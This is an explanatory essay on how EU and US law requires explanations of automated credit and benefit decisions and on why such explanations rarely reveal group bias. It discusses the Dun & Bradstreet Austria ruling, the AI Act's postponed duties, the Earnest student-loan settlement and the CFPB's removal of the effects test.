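Raising this trust isn't obviously desirable. The recipients were considering a system that would wrongly reject more people like them, so their reluctance to accept it was reasonable given what they knew. Error rates don't fully explain their caution, however, since many participants in the British study of Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, preferred a human caseworker even to an AI that was equally fast and accurate.

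## What regulators require and how they find bias

European and American laws require organisations to explain some of their decisions, because a right of appeal is of little use to someone who doesn't know why an official or a model rejected her. These laws mainly help people contest their own cases. A person who receives an explanation usually can't detect a disparity between groups, because she sees only her own case and the disparity shows only across many.

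### A phone contract in Vienna

The main European duty comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and applies when an organisation makes an important decision about someone by purely automated means. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 usually lets them request human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

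The leading ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known in the judgment as CK, a contract worth €10 a month because the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrets protected it from telling her any more, and lost in 2019.

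It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic facts about her "equal weighting". According to the Viennese court that later took up her case, the information she received, including a score, indicated that her credit was very good. The explanation was easy to follow, but it contradicted the decision.

The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the 2019 ruling, nevertheless decided that the company had told her enough. CK challenged this too, and the court asked an expert what she would need. The expert listed:

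- the facts about her that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the ranges within which different facts receive the same value
- the scores that the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest

In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data, in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula alone nor a description of every step meets this standard. The Court suggested that the Viennese court could accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result.

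Such an account might tell CK that she would have passed with two more years at the same address. Collier ran a similar test at St George's. If she learned that a man with the same record would have got the contract, she would have found direct discrimination from a single case. But she would probably miss a proxy, because she might learn that a different address would have helped without learning who lives there. The company also chooses which variations to mention, so it could give a harmless-looking explanation for a biased model's decision.

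Only the last item on the expert's list, a year of scores, covers anyone besides CK. The expert wanted these scores to check the explanation, but they could also show whether women or older people score worse, if the file recorded sex and age. Under the ruling, a company that believes such material contains trade secrets or other people's protected data must give it to the authority or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow this blanket rule. Data protection authorities can also demand any information they need for their work. Officials can therefore see many cases while CK sees only one, but the ruling doesn't require them to compare groups.

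The GDPR right does not always apply when a person makes the final decision. The Court narrowed this gap in 2023, when it held that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it (Arthur Cox, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*). But staff at the Dutch student finance agency reviewed the agency's scores and chose whom to visit, and the right may well not cover a decision like that.

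### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers more decisions made partly by people. Its main duties concern "high-risk" systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on such a system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

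The right in Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides it. BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, takes this to mean that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR right does. According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, Article 86 may have limited practical effect for this reason. If so, it mainly extends the right to cases in which an official decides with a model's help.

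*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes two other provisions, which concern the people who use the system. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output, and to come with instructions that describe the system's capabilities and limitations. Article 14 requires human overseers who can interpret the output correctly and know the danger of relying on it too much. Such oversight may be difficult in practice, as it was for the hospital clinicians who saw heatmaps from a biased model.

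Article 13 also requires providers to report, when appropriate, how a system performs for particular groups of people. Of these duties, this is the closest to an outcome audit. Providers give the results to the organisation that uses the system, not to the applicant.

Articles 13 and 14 don't apply yet. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit assessment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. One reason was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Systems on the market before the new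 dates will generally be covered only if their makers change them significantly, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. A lender that starts using a model in mid-2027 could therefore avoid the duties for some time.

It is less clear whether people can already use Article 86. The Omnibus did not postpone the part of the Act that contains it, and the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so a court may have to settle the question.

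Since July 2026, providers and users of any AI system may process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that could harm people's rights. This should make audits easier. The auditors of the Dutch student grants had no such data on individuals and had to work from group totals. However, the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the provision expressly does not require anyone to look for bias.

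### American refusal notices

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires a lender that refuses an application to tell the applicant the specific reasons. The details are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. This duty dates from the 1970s and applies whether a person or a model made the decision.

A truthful notice can identify a suspicious input, but even a large collection of notices can't show how the lender treats groups, because it leaves out the people whom the lender approved. Suppose a charity collects all 100 refusal notices from a lender with 1,000 applicants, and finds that 60 went to black applicants. The charity can't tell from these notices whether the lender refused black applicants at a higher rate, because it doesn't know how many applied. If 600 of the applicants were black, the lender refused 10%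 of them and 10% of everyone else. If only 300 were black, it refused 20% of them and about 6% of everyone else.

| Duty | Status in December 2026 | Who receives the explanation | Could it reveal a group disparity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | In force | The person whom an automated decision affects | No, though it could expose direct use of a trait such as sex |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | The organisation that uses the system | Yes, if the provider reports performance by group |
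| AI Act, Article 14 | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Staff who oversee the system | Only if they keep track of results across many cases |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Unclear | The person whom the decision affects | No, though it could give grounds for suspicion |
| US refusal notices | In force | The refused applicant | No, though it could name a proxy |

### The Earnest settlement

A Massachusetts case shows how the American duty can fail and what an investigator with access to a lender's files can find. On 10 July 2025 the state's attorney general, Andrea Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. The details come from the settlement document, her office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*. Earnest denied all the allegations and settled to avoid a lawsuit, so no court has tested them.

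Earnest's first model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard. People chose the inputs and weights they expected to predict default. One input was the "cohort default rate", a federal figure for how often borrowers from a college default. Two applicants with the same income and debts could get different scores because borrowers from their colleges had defaulted at different rates. The attorney general alleged that this input penalised black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, in both approvals and loan terms. Earnest stopped using it in September 2017, nearly eight years before the settlement.

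Until 2018, staff could also override the model's recommendations. Earnest had no written policy on when to do this and didn't routinely record the overrides. An underwriter might offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. Staff discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages. According to the attorney general, Earnest then designed a second model, for new student loans, at least partly to replicate these earlier decisions. Franglen had built the St George's program in much the same way, by copying the selectors' decisions.

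Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact, meaning worse results for a protected group, whether or not anyone intended them. Its policy required written certification that each new lending criterion complied with its fair lending rules, but the compliance officer never received any.

The refusal notices were often unreliable. Staff who rejected an application by hand chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Some versions of the menu left out educational inputs that the models used, such as the default rate and the college's rank. If the real reason was missing, staff picked another one. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons automatically. When this model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the lending model had declined the application, without being able to see how it had reached that decision. An applicant who lost points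 because of her college might therefore have received a letter that gave a different reason.

The table sorts the main allegations by the kind of evidence behind them, as far as the settlement reveals it.

| Allegation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The scorecard used colleges' default rates | The model's inputs |
| This penalised black and Hispanic applicants more often | A comparison of outcomes, presumably, but the settlement contains no figures or method |
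| Until June 2023, Earnest automatically rejected applicants who had neither citizenship nor a green card | Its written rules and records of refusals |
| Refusal notices gave wrong or vague reasons | The menu, set against the models' inputs |
| Staff treated some similar applicants differently | Policies, internal messages and individual cases |
| Earnest did not test its models | Its policies and records |

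Most of these findings came from reading rules, inputs and records. For the automatic rejections, the attorney general alleged only a "risk" of unequal outcomes by national origin, not a measured disparity. Only the claim about race needs a comparison of groups. It is also the hardest to assess, because a reader can't tell how large the disparity was, or whether investigators measured it before or after they noticed the input.

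The regulators probably knew what to look for. *Disparate Impact Lives* (Gray, Hall and colleagues, 2025), a law firm's note on the case, describes colleges' default rates as an old concern of federal officials and private plaintiffs that had faded as lenders changed their practices. Someone who knows that history will recognise the proxy in a scorecard at once, but would be much more likely to miss a new one.

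The settlement combines both approaches. Earnest must test its lending models for discrimination every year, and again after events such as an update or a credible complaint from an employee. It may no longer use colleges' default rates or ranks, or automatically reject people without green cards. It must have methods to ensure that its models are interpretable and that every notice gives accurate reasons. It must also report to the attorney general, first on a review of its compliance and then every year for three years.

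The requirement for interpretable models concerns refusal notices, while the testing concerns compliance with discrimination law. This division seems sensible because an interpretable model helps a lender state its reasons correctly but, as in Amsterdam, doesn't show how its errors are distributed across groups.

Earnest must also keep each application's inputs, the model's prediction, the decision, the price and the later repayment record. That is nearly everything an outcome audit needs, but it doesn't include race. Regulation B limits the collection of data on race, so the testers may have to estimate it from names and addresses.

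### The federal retreat and the role of the states

Under Regulation B's "effects test", a lending practice could be illegal if it had a discriminatory effect that the lender couldn't justify, even if nobody meant to discriminate. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* traces the test to 1977. The test gave lenders a legal reason to compare outcomes by group.

In April 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to stop using disparate impact. A year later the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. It argued that ECOA's text doesn't mention disparate impact or contain the language about effects that other statutes use, and that earlier regulators had relied on the law's legislative history (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule*, 2026). The CFPB adopted the rule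 as proposed, though most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received were opposed (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*).

Two nonprofits, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, sued in May 2026 together with two fair lending consultancies. The consultancies may have a commercial interest in the old rule, since it gave lenders a reason to pay for testing. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the new rule during the case, and written arguments are scheduled to continue until 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the case to reach the Supreme Court eventually and thinks the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB.

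The revised rule still forbids intentional discrimination. But a lender that used colleges' default rates without intending to discriminate would no longer violate Regulation B merely because this disadvantaged black applicants. For much consumer lending, federal law still requires lenders to explain each refusal but no longer holds them liable for unintended disparities. This change matters because explanations may not be enough to reveal hidden bias. Some of Earnest's notices left out the input that the attorney general objected to.

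KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the change does not affect the Fair Housing Act or state disparate impact laws. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules. Gray and colleagues argue that state officials are in some ways better equipped than federal ones, because they can use broad consumer protection laws and enforce some federal laws, including ECOA.

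That last power may now be less useful. The Massachusetts attorney general argued that each use of the default rate violated ECOA and therefore state law as well. The revised regulation weakens this argument for anything a lender does after July 2026. Her office also argued that the practice was unfair under state law in its own right, and a similar case today would probably have to rely mainly on that second argument. State law would protect borrowers in Massachusetts, but not borrowers in states that have no such law or whose officials don't want to use it.

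### What regulators need

Teodorescu and colleagues argue for outcome tests. They object that the AI Act requires developers to avoid discrimination without specifying any measure of fairness. They propose a public dashboard of standard measures for each system, based on yearly self-assessments that an outside body could audit. They also warn that explanation tools can miss a bias and so give researchers false confidence in a model.

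Any measure a regulator names needs a careful definition. Their own proposal defines "equalized odds" as equal true positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups, but these two rates always add up to 100%, so the second condition adds nothing to the first. The usual definition requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. A regulator who adopted their version would not compare how often a model wrongly flags people in each group, and so would have missed the disparity in false positives that ProPublica found in COMPAS.

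The number of groups is another difficulty. Seven protected attributes with only two values each would produce 2,186 groups to check, from "women" to combinations of all seven traits. Teodorescu and colleagues calculate that seven attributes would require 5,040 scores, but that is the number of ways to order seven things. Many of the groups would be too small for a reliable result. A regulator would have to choose which ones to check, and Amsterdam's choice left out parents.

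BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that people who don't know why they were refused can't spot errors or discrimination, or decide whether to complain. It recommends that a person first ask for an explanation and then take any sign of a violation to the authorities.

BEUC probably expects too much of explanations when it suggests they could reveal that a system had learned from biased data or that nobody had validated it properly. Article 86 requires an explanation of only the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and few companies would volunteer the rest. BEUC wants official guidelines that would require more.

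Its argument about contesting decisions is much stronger. An outcome test would not have helped CK, whose problem was that the company's account of her credit contradicted its decision, or Glenn Rodríguez, the prisoner with the mistake on his COMPAS form. A lender could have identical error rates for every group and still refuse someone because a clerk mistyped her income.

Reasons also help regulators find the cause of a disparity. If a test had shown that Earnest refused black applicants more often than white applicants with similar finances, the attorney general would still have needed the list of inputs and the rules for overriding the model to tell whether the scorecard or the underwriters caused the difference.

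The advocates of outcome tests, however, have the better argument about how to detect a disparity. A complaint can start an investigation, as Collier's did at St George's, but Collier had seen the program at work. Applicants who received a false reason from Earnest had much less evidence. A regulator who receives 50 complaints that mention the same input has a useful lead, but complainants aren't a fair sample of applicants and include none who were approved, so the regulator still needs the lender's complete records.

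The record-keeping clause in the Earnest settlement is important because nobody can properly test a lender's outcomes later unless the lender has kept the inputs, decision and repayment history for each application. The same files would let an investigator rerun a refused application and check whether the reason given in the refusal letter was true.
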